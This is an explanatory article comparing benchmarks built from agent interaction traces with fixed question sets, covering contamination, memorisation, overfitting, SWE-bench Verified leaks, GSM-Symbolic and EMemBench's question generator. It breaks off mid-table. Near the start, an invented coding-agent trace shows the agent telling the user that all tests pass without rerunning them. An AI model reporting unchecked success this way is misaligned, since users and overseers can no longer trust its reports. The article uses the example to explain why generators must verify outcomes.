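# Benchmarks generated from interaction traces, compared with fixed question sets

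## What is a benchmark generated from interaction traces?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Researchers give several models the same questions or tasks, score the responses by the same rules and compare the results. Most benchmarks are fixed question sets, which people write once and give unchanged to every later model. A well-known example is HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It became a widely used standard for testing how well models write code, according to *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

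Some newer benchmarks are built from traces, which are logs of AI agents at work. An agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by running commands, editing files or playing a game, and that receives the results of its actions. A program called the generator turns a trace into test questions or tasks, so a new trace gives a new test. A model is unlikely to have learned in training the answers to questions about a run that took place last week. It is less clear how far this protection goes and what its drawbacks are.

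### Items, ground truth and traces

A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is a question or task with a way of scoring it. Chen and colleagues write a fixed benchmark as a triple (X, Y, S), where X is the prompts, Y is the expected outputs and S is the function that compares a model's output with the expected one. The expected output, or ground truth, for "What is 17 times 6?" is 102. For a programming task, it is usually a set of software tests that the finished program has to pass. When many different responses would be acceptable, the benchmark's makers write criteria instead, and a second language model, called an LLM judge, often applies them.

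A benchmark's ground truth can be wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking item on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The model failed the item as written, although its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

A trace is the ordered record of what an agent saw, did and received back during one run. Papers also call it a trajectory, a log, a session or a transcript. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions, normally writes the trace during the run. In the short invented trace below, a user has told a coding agent that the due date on an invoice is wrong.

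| Step | What the agent did | What it received back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the file invoice.py | 84 lines of code |
| 2 | Ran the program's 12 tests | 11 passed, 1 failed (due date) |
| 3 | Changed line 40 from 14 days to 30 days | File saved |
| 4 | Told the user that all tests pass | Nothing |

The agent didn't run the tests again after step 3, so its message at step 4 is only a claim. Anthropic makes the same point with a booking agent, whose transcript may end by saying that the flight is booked, though the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A generator that accepted agents' claims without checking them would attach false answers to some of its questions, so it needs either a record of what happened or a way to verify the outcome.

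### Contamination, memorisation and overfitting

People who distrust fixed question sets usually object to one of three faults. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone, and new items fix some of them better than others.

Contamination means that a model's training data contain test items, their answers or close copies. Suppose an item asks for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime. If the same sentence appears on a web page in a model's training data, the item is contaminated for that model, whether or not the model learned anything from the page. Chen and colleagues, who give this example, also count the item as contaminated when the test version only adds an opening line about being a helpful code assistant. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about such rewordings.

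Other papers define contamination more broadly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes translations of an item and discussions derived from it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training on other items from roughly the same distribution, such as training on one random half of a benchmark and testing on the other. By that definition, training a model on a generator's output from last year contaminates this year's test from the same generator, even if no two items match. The narrower definition would not count this as contamination, so calling a generated benchmark "contamination-free" assumes the narrower definition.

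A model memorises when it answers from a stored copy of the item, or of the item's pattern, instead of working the answer out. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, one of which contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." A model that sees only "Jerica is" and continues with exactly the remaining words is very probably reciting, since nobody could deduce them from the first two.

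*LogitTrace* (2025) defines memorisation formally. A model has memorised a text if there is some context in which the average log-probability it gives to the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) reaches a set threshold, and the log-probability of the whole text exceeds that of the best alternative by a set margin. The definition deliberately leaves out training data because outsiders usually cannot find out what a model was trained on. Contamination makes memorisation possible but does not guarantee it, since a model may process a page once among billions during training and retain nothing usable.

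Overfitting means gains on a benchmark that do not carry over to new items of the same kind. It can come from choosing prompts, settings or whole models by their scores as easily as from training, so it can happen even if the questions never leaked. Suppose a team tries forty differently worded prompts on the same 200 questions, none of which were in the training data, then keeps the best prompt and reports its score, 78%. On 200 new questions of the same kind, that prompt scores 71%, because the team picked the one that happened to suit the first 200.

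In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is its performance across all similar questions. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A gap between a model's two figures does not prove overfitting, because any finite set of questions will suit some models slightly better than others by luck. The gap becomes a problem when someone tries to raise a model's score on those particular questions.

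Evaluators usually address this by holding items back. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from NAAIMES, a network through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on AI testing. It advises evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one part of the items, typically 70% to 80%, and to report results only on a part they have not looked at. It lists failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in automated evaluation. A generator can serve the same purpose by producing the unseen items after the tuning is over.

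### Four ways to get items

The oldest way to make a benchmark is to write its items by hand. This is slow, and the items are new only until somebody publishes them, but it can still protect against contamination for a while. For that reason, software engineers wrote original tasks for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*.

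Generating questions from templates takes less work. A template is a question pattern with slots, such as "[Name] has [number] apples and gives away [number]. How many are left?" GSM-Symbolic uses templates for mathematical word problems. *ClawForge* (2026) uses them for tasks that agents carry out through a command line, with slots for details such as a city, a recipient or a due date. Its generator produces the instruction, starting state, reference solution and checks together, so that they all match the values in the slots. A benchmark whose makers fill the templates once and publish the result is another fixed question set. Refilling the templates changes the names and numbers, and often the answer, but only within the range the designer allowed.

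Benchmark makers can also collect questions that others have recently published, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do with competition problems, or derive items from traces. The table shows what differs from one test to the next, assuming that the makers of these two kinds of benchmark collect new material each time.

| How the items arise | Wording | Facts | Answer | Environment | What stays the same |
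|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write them | Same | Same | Same | Same | Everything |
| A program fills templates once | Same | Same | Same | Same | Everything, until somebody refills the templates |
| Editors collect newly published questions | New | New | New | Often none | Subject, format, scoring |
| A generator derives them from new traces | New, or an old pattern with new contents | New | New | A new state, often of a familiar game or set of tools | The generator, any templates in it, the scoring rules |

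The last row is easy to misread, because a trace-based generator may also use templates that never change. For example, the template "How many tests failed the first time the agent ran them?" has the answer 1 for the invoice trace. For another agent's run, the answer may be 3, or there may be no answer because that agent never ran the tests. The apple template is just as fixed, but the number of apples is set by a designer, or by a random number within the designer's limits, while the number of failed tests depends on what happened in the run. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fills a few dozen fixed templates in this way from whichever game an agent has just played. Fixed templates can therefore produce items that vary from run to run, though they still leave a pattern for models to learn, as Li and colleagues concede.

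A benchmark generated from traces stays fresh only if its makers keep running the generator on newer traces. Lu and colleagues turned records of real programming sessions into CropChat, a benchmark of 242 tasks from 61 public software projects. Every task comes from a trace, but the released list is a fixed question set and will become outdated like any other. Such a version is a frozen release, whereas a live release is a later version that the makers build from newer traces by the same procedure.

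A trace must also record a run that actually took place, which makes *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) a borderline case. *A Matter of TASTE* trains a statistical model on sequences of tool names, draws varied sequences from it and builds a complete task around each, with a matching user instruction and database records. Each sequence resembles a trace with only the tool names kept. However, no agent has carried out these particular runs, and the facts in the tasks are invented to fit, so the method is closer to an unusually flexible template than to a log.

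### Where traces come from and what they become

Games are the most convenient source of interaction traces because the software records exactly where the player was and what they were carrying. A program can then look up the answer to a question without human help.

Research runs are carried out to study agents, not because the work needed doing. Laboratories accumulate many of them. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), for example, draws on 2,677 scored attempts at coding tasks, made from April to July 2026 by agents running on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and on 1,132 older runs published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) uses runs to create new problems. Agents start from an existing task and explore variations of it, and each success yields a new problem and a trace that another agent has replayed and checked.

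Traces can also come from real use, where a person wanted something done. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 252,557 sessions recorded over six weeks from two agent systems, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for more general tasks. These traces are the closest to what agents do outside the laboratory. They also contain people's private information, which Min and colleagues had to remove before starting their research.

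A generator can make quite different things from any of these sources, as the invoice trace shows. One is a question whose answer a program can compute, such as "Which line did the agent change at step 3?" The program reads the answer, line 40, from the trace, so no human has to mark it.

Another is a repeatable task. The generator restores the invoice program to its state before step 1, gives the user's request to a new agent and runs the due-date test when the agent finishes. The new agent does not have to take the same steps as the old one. Programmers call the due-date test a fail-to-pass test because it fails before the correction and should pass after it. *REAP* (2026), from Meta, describes a pipeline that builds such tasks from real developers' sessions.

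The third product is a continuation, in which the generator keeps the record up to the end of step 3 and has another model write step 4. The test is whether that model runs the tests before it reports success. Min and colleagues build their items from moments like this one, where the original agent went wrong, and an LLM judge or a panel of them grades the next move. The original agent's move is, if anything, an example to avoid rather than the model answer. *DuMateBench* (2026) falls between a continuation and a repeatable task. It cuts a user's session at a chosen point, discards everything the agent produced afterwards and restores the files to their state at that point, so that a new agent can carry out the next piece of work in full.

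In all of these benchmarks, new questions are harder to memorise than questions that have been on the internet for years. But if each model plays its own game, two models may no longer get the same test. For example, one may be asked about a cellar that the other never entered.

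## Why do fixed question sets lose their value?

Scores on a fixed question set can rise without models getting better at the subject. Leaked test items and selection by score can cause this. It can also happen when a model trains so much on one type of question that it learns the template and the usual answers.

Much of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems require only basic arithmetic, and 1,319 of them form the test. By June 2024 the best models answered more than 95% correctly, and researchers wanted to know how much of that score reflected mathematical ability rather than familiarity with the problems.

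### Test items in the training data

Benchmark questions can leak into training data without anyone cheating. Someone publishes a benchmark with its answers, other people paste the items into papers, forum posts and code repositories, and a crawler gathers those pages for training. Developers commonly delete documents that share long runs of words with a known benchmark, but this filter misses reworded copies, so the model still trains on them.

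To measure how much value GSM8K had lost, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a comparable set of new problems called GSM1k. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, had annotators look at three GSM8K problems and write new ones of similar difficulty without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this step and 1,375 passed a further audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so the team discarded more problems until the sizes matched, which left 1,205.

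GSM1k is only a useful replacement for GSM8K if it is equally hard, so the team compared the two. Nineteen people tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, and they succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes per set, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k may be a little easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models whose training data predate GSM8K, each scored about the same on both sets.

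In mid-2024, the models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost all Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k, whatever their size, while the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test items also tended to have larger gaps, which would be expected if they had memorized some of it. The rank correlation was about 0.6 (the paper reports its square, 0.36). A web summary from Scale Labs instead gives a largest drop of 13% and a squared correlation of 0.32.

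Even the models with large gaps could do the mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones than that Mistral protected only its largest model from leaks. If so, contamination distorts scores most for models of middling ability, which can solve some of the problems and recite memorized answers to others.

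Later papers interpret the GSM1k result more cautiously. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that memorisation would produce such a gap, but so would a new set that is harder in some way that wasn't controlled for, or models that have adapted to GSM8K's style. It proposes first checking whether superficial features are enough to distinguish the two sets. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence of exposure in this one study, without ruling out other causes. The human checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but questions that are equally hard for people aren't always equally hard for models.

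Researchers still use GSM1k to investigate suspicious scores. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), general chat models called SDAR-Chat sometimes beat the researchers' own reasoning models on GSM8K, but they scored 2% to 7% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The paper describes GSM1k as having no chance of being in existing training data, which was a safer assumption in 2024. Zhang and colleagues kept the set private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, and even a clean replacement can leak into training data once it is public.

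*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested four small open models for signs of the benchmark's text. The baseline, an older model called Pythia-1.4B, had a contamination score of 1.3% on GSM8K. All four models scored far higher, and Falcon3-3B-Instruct reached 78.1%. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the baseline scored 14.8% and the four models ranged from 26.3% to 70.8%. After a minimal change to GSM8K's wording, every model's score fell to 0.0%.

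The paper concludes that the models solve a substantial fraction of the problems from memory. The zero suggests that the models had stored GSM8K's wording. It is weaker evidence of how they reach their answers, because a model can recognise a problem and still work it out. Measuring how much the leak raises scores requires comparing accuracy on old and new items, as GSM1k does, or on items published before and after a model's training cutoff.

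### SWE-bench Verified: leaked solutions and faulty tests

Leaks in tests of coding agents often expose a finished solution. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well models repair software. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code as it stood before the repair. Its changes must then pass hidden tests, including fail-to-pass tests for the fault and others that check that nothing else has broken.

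In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting good work, and leaked solutions raise them by letting models pass without doing the work.

OpenAI found the faulty tests when it examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, even though three experts had checked every task before the benchmark's release. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task is to write a program that reads Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other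 name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task didn't describe. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three faults.

These percentages cover only the hardest tasks, so they overstate how faulty the whole benchmark is. 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

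OpenAI first suspected leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. In one task, which involves the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning and placed it in roughly the right version of Django.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns. All three recited parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from the original code, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact repair for a task when told little more than its identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

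Leaks and faulty tests make each other worse. An agent that already knows the name get_annotation can pass a test that requires that exact name, even though knowing it shows no programming skill. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, partly for this reason, but did not estimate how many points the leaks added to any model's score.

New tasks would fix the leaks, at least for a while, but not the narrow tests, because a program that turns last week's coding session into a task can attach a test just as narrow. OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, another fixed question set, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks and no model recited a complete solution. It also called for more tasks that experts write privately, but conceded that these take a lot of resources.

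### Learning the template

A model can also benefit from practice on questions that resemble the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second may complete a familiar pattern. Over thousands of examples, a model can learn that "gives away" usually means subtraction, that every number in the problem usually matters, and that the answer is usually a small whole number.

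*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of what happens when the details of a benchmark's questions change. The researchers turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates. In one problem, a collection of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. They filled each template with 50 new sets of names and numbers, then gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models.

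| Model | Original 100 problems | Average over 50 new versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | −11.5 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 74.0% | −6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 |

Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names. When only the names changed, the original score was close to the average for the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that test items had leaked. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models match patterns from their training data and cannot reason logically.

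Some of the published figures look unreliable. In five pairs, a base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same average and spread on the new questions. For example, Gemma-7b and its tuned version both average 25.6%, although one scored 50% on the original problems and the other 33%. The matches are probably a copying error, and they affect some of the largest changes in the results.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov on the ICLR conference blog, also objected, on statistical grounds, to the surprise Mirzadeh and colleagues expressed at how much scores varied between sets of 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst of the 50 sets were about 15 points apart. But if a model has an 82% chance of answering any question correctly, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of 3.8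 points, so the best and worst of 50 such sets would be about 17 points apart by chance alone.

The new questions may also have been harder. In the toy problem, the original answer is 14 bouncy balls, but the template allows only answers from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original question. Larger numbers lead to more arithmetic slips. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes such slips and estimated its chance of getting all three sums in this problem right at 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the same change in numbers changed the estimate by only 0.8 points.

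In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their own test treats the score on the original 100 problems as exact, but a score of 88% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, a range that includes the 82.1%.

The most careful reanalysis so far is by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical method that accounts for the 50 versions of each original problem. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant drop, even before correcting for the number of models tested. The numbers in the new questions were larger than in the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

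Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the four new formats. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic. Only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, had drops for which they could offer no explanation other than learned patterns. However, the other 12 models may have had real drops that were too small to detect with only 100 original problems. All the models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the best models of 2026.

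GSM-Symbolic has a more basic limit. It keeps the template and changes the contents, so it can catch a model that has memorised the number 14, but a model that has practised the template will do well on all 50 versions. Detecting that kind of practice requires problems with a different structure, which GSM1k's human writers were free to invent.

The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. One problem asks for the number of kiwis someone picked over three days, with the added remark that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65%, according to the paper.

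*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added remarks were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 problems. The models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which remarks were irrelevant and kept only 117. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer, such as a second price for the same item. On the 117, the models lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. A second model kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is unclear, but the drop also disappeared on its selection. Most of the 2024 drop seems to have come from bad questions, and people who generate test items by the thousand can easily make the same mistake.

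### Right once and right every time

Recent models still make mistakes when questions change slightly, even very easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly.

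*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across both the repeats and the variants in each question family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. All five models got every family right when they needed only one success in several attempts, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so reliably.

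This drop could come from occasional mistakes rather than from memorisation, where a model knows one version of a question and fails on its variants. A stricter rule lowers the score of any model that makes occasional mistakes. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try and its mistakes are independent, it gets four tries in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴ = 0.885) and sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. Occasional mistakes could therefore easily produce an average of 85.8%.

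Memorisation does not explain other details well. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for the exam, so the models had no old answers to reproduce. They also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so they built the exam from known weak points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and misreading a picture is a different problem from having memorised a text. It would be evidence of memorisation if a model answered a long-published question correctly every time but regularly failed on new versions of equal difficulty. The combined score does not separate this pattern from inconsistent answers to the same question.

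### Choosing the best score

The top score on a fixed question set can overstate a model's ability even if the questions never leak. Suppose 1,000 models answer the same 500 questions, and each model has an independent 50% chance of getting each question right. One model's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model should score about 57%, although it is no better than the others. On 500 new questions, its expected score would be 50%.

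The size of this bonus depends on how many models compete and how long the test is.

| Equally good models tried | Expected bonus with 500 questions | Expected bonus with 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

Ten attempts at a test produce almost half the score bonus that a thousand do. Different prompts for one system count as attempts too, so a single team can get most of the bonus in an afternoon. Making the test ten times longer reduces the bonus only by a factor of about three.

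Machine-learning researchers worried about this long before chatbots, because whole fields had tuned their systems on the same few test sets for years. In 2019, Recht and colleagues made new versions of two heavily used image-recognition test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and their study inspired Zhang and colleagues' GSM1k. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was 11 to 14 points lower, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those with the highest scores on the old images tended to lose the least. If luck had put those models on top, they should have lost more than the rest. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

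Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants can repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, while the final ranking depends on a part they cannot see. Scores on the two parts usually agreed well, with little sign of serious overfitting.

One reason is that real models' results are much less independent than coin tosses. Models tend to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. In the example above, if any two models' results on a question had a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected bonus would shrink from 7.2 points to 3.6. Real models also differ in ability, and when the differences are large, the winner usually is the best one.

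These findings are reassuring about using a test to choose between models, but they come from settings where people mostly did not train on the test items. Developers of language models may both choose between models using a test and train on its items, often without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues also tested some lesser-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard for open models, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. We cannot tell from the gap alone whether the developers picked versions that happened to score well on GSM8K, trained on similar problems, or trained on the test itself.

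### What fixed sets do well

The main advantage of a fixed question set is that every model answers the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions and score 80% and 78%. The better model alone is right on 20 questions, and the other alone is right on 10. The two-point difference then has a standard error of 1.1 points. If each model had answered a separate set of 500 questions drawn from the same pool, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and the difference would be indistinguishable from noise. A benchmark that gives every model new items loses this precision unless it has another way to make the results comparable.

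A fixed question set also gives people time to find its mistakes. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 problems at random from GSM8K's test set and checked the cases where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the official answer. The researchers corrected eleven wrong answers and removed nine ambiguous questions.

A 2% error rate in a benchmark matters a great deal when the best models score above 95%, because the benchmark may be at fault for much of the remainder. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove such errors. They then found that leading models still made real mistakes on elementary word problems. Every later user of a fixed set benefits from these corrections. Items that a generator produces for one test and then discards are never checked as carefully, so their quality depends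 on the generator.

Fixed question sets and regularly updated benchmarks are more evenly matched on cost. In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) say that hand-made fixed sets are expensive to develop and quickly become too easy, but that regularly updated benchmarks are also expensive because people usually have to write the new material. The makers of a fixed set pay most of its cost once, and anyone who later tests another model pays only to run the test.

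Dsouza and colleagues also propose a way to extend the use of an old benchmark. They describe its tasks by settings such as grid size or number of steps, and have a language model adjust these settings until another model reaches a chosen score. On three kinds of task, the results came within 5% to 13% of the target on average. This restores the benchmark's difficulty, but scores on the adjusted version can't be compared directly with earlier scores.

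Fixed question sets work best for tracking progress over several years. A laboratory can give a 2021 benchmark to a 2026 model and compare the result with every earlier score, if it uses the same prompt and scoring rules. When GPT-2 and GPT-4 answer the same GSM8K problems, contamination may account for a few points of the difference, but the gap is still large enough to show which model is better at arithmetic. Fixed sets are less reliable for comparing models that are only a few points apart, because leaked questions, practice and lucky choices can all produce differences of that size.

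## How are questions and answers computed from a game log?

A test with new questions every time also needs new answers, and checking thousands of them by hand is impractical. *EMemBench*, which Li and colleagues released in January 2026 and later revised, tests each agent on the game it has just played and computes the answers from the game's records.

An agent first plays a game for up to 200 steps. Fifteen of the 16 games are text adventures such as Zork, which run on a research interface called Jericho. In these, the agent reads a description of a place and types a command such as "open mailbox". The other game, Crafter, is a simple game similar to Minecraft. The agent sees a small picture of its surroundings and picks one of 17 actions, trying to gather materials and make tools without starving.

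During play, a program logs what the agent sees and does. It also logs the game's state, including parts the agent never sees, such as Crafter's full map. The generator then writes about 80 questions from this log, and the same agent answers them without access to the hidden parts.

### From log to question

Let τ be the trace and H the game state that the program recorded. The generator G turns them into a list of items:

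G(τ, H) = {(q₁, y₁, m₁), …, (q_N, y_N, m_N)}

Each item has a question q, an answer y and metadata m. The metadata give the question's type, its difficulty and the steps that contain the evidence. The log below is an invented example, short enough to work through by hand.

| Step | Location before the action | Action | Game's reply | Carrying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Garden | east | You enter the kitchen. | Nothing |
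| 2 | Kitchen | take lamp | Taken. | Lamp |
| 3 | Kitchen | down | You enter the cellar. | Lamp |
| 4 | Cellar | take key | Taken. | Lamp, key |
| 5 | Cellar | up | You enter the kitchen. | Lamp, key |
| 6 | Kitchen | drop lamp | Dropped. | Key |
| 7 | Kitchen | north | You enter the hall. | Key |
| 8 | Hall | unlock chest | The chest is empty. | Key |
| 9 | Hall | south | You enter the kitchen. | Key |
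| 10 | Kitchen | take lamp | Taken. | Key, lamp |

The generator first builds two indexes. The timeline index lists everything that happened at each step. For step 7, it shows that the agent was in the kitchen and typed "north". The event index lists changes the generator finds by comparing steps. In this log, it shows that the agent gained the lamp at step 2, gained the key at step 4, dropped the lamp at step 6 and gained it again at step 10.

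Each template is a small program that works in four steps. One template has the form "After first obtaining [item], what action is executed [number] steps later?"

1. It selects the evidence. The event index shows that the agent first gained the key at step 4, and the template adds 3 to reach step 7.
2. It writes the question: "After first obtaining the key, what action is executed 3 steps later?"
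3. It computes the answer. The timeline index gives "north" for step 7.
4. It records the metadata, including the fact that the evidence is at steps 4 and 7.

A template also has conditions that make its questions answerable. This one requires that the agent gained the item and that the log continues for long enough. The generator would reject "7 steps later" for the key because the log has no step 11. It lists every way to fill a template, removes those that fail the conditions and draws a random sample from the rest. With a fixed random seed, the same log always gives the same sample.

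Without a cap, the templates that are easiest to fill would supply most of the test's questions. "What action did you execute at step [number]?" has ten valid versions for this log, whereas "How many steps after first obtaining [item] did you obtain it again?" has only one, about the lamp. Li and colleagues capped each kind of question at two in their experiments.

Another template generates questions about how many distinct locations the agent visited between two steps. For steps 2 to 9, the timeline index lists the kitchen at steps 2 and 3, the cellar at 4 and 5, the kitchen again at 6 and 7, and the hall at 8 and 9, so the answer is 3. All eight steps are evidence for this question, and an agent that overlooks the cellar will get it wrong.

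The generator also produces questions that have no answer, by filling an ordinary template with something that exists in the game but not in the trace. For example, if the game has a rope in a shed that the agent never entered, the generator can produce the question "At which step did you first gain the rope?", for which the only correct response is "not answerable".

This rule can fail. According to the paper, the generator may use any ordinary template, including one for questions about whether the agent had a certain item at a certain step. If the item is the rope, "no" is a valid answer, but the rule would mark it wrong. The generator therefore needs to exclude such templates.

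Finally, a language model rewords the questions so that agents can't simply learn the phrasing. It is told to keep the meaning, the numbers and the game's own terms, and what the paper calls lightweight checks remove rewordings that fail. The answer still comes from the template, so a rewording that alters the meaning can leave a question with the wrong answer. For example, if the agent moved from the kitchen to the hall at step 7, "Where were you before your action at step 7?" has the answer "kitchen", but "Where were you at step 7?" could also mean the hall.

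### What the agents scored

The 39 ordinary templates for the text games and 37 for Crafter test six abilities, and the unanswerable questions test a seventh. Single-hop questions need one fact from the log. Multi-hop questions, such as the one about the key, use one event to find another. Induction questions require counting or finding a pattern over many steps. The remaining types cover space, time and logic. The logic questions are mostly about what the agent was carrying and why things happened.

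Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B on the text games, and GPT-5.1, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-38B on Crafter. Each model answered once with the log of its run in the prompt, which is closer to looking things up than to remembering them. It also answered using memory software, which stores notes during play and retrieves them later. Li and colleagues used Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM for the text games, but only A-MEM could handle Crafter's pictures.

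Qwen3-32B with A-MEM had the best overall accuracy on the text games, at 51.9%, and GPT-5.1 with the log in its prompt had the best on Crafter, at 43.8%. The table gives the highest score for each type of question, so the figures in a column come from different systems. It also gives scores for people who could consult the log of their own game.

| Type of question | Best system, text games | People with log, text games | Best system, Crafter | People with log, Crafter |
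|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 76.7% | 80.6% | 63.0% | 85.5% |
| Multi-hop | 35.7% | 59.4% | 45.1% | 38.1% |
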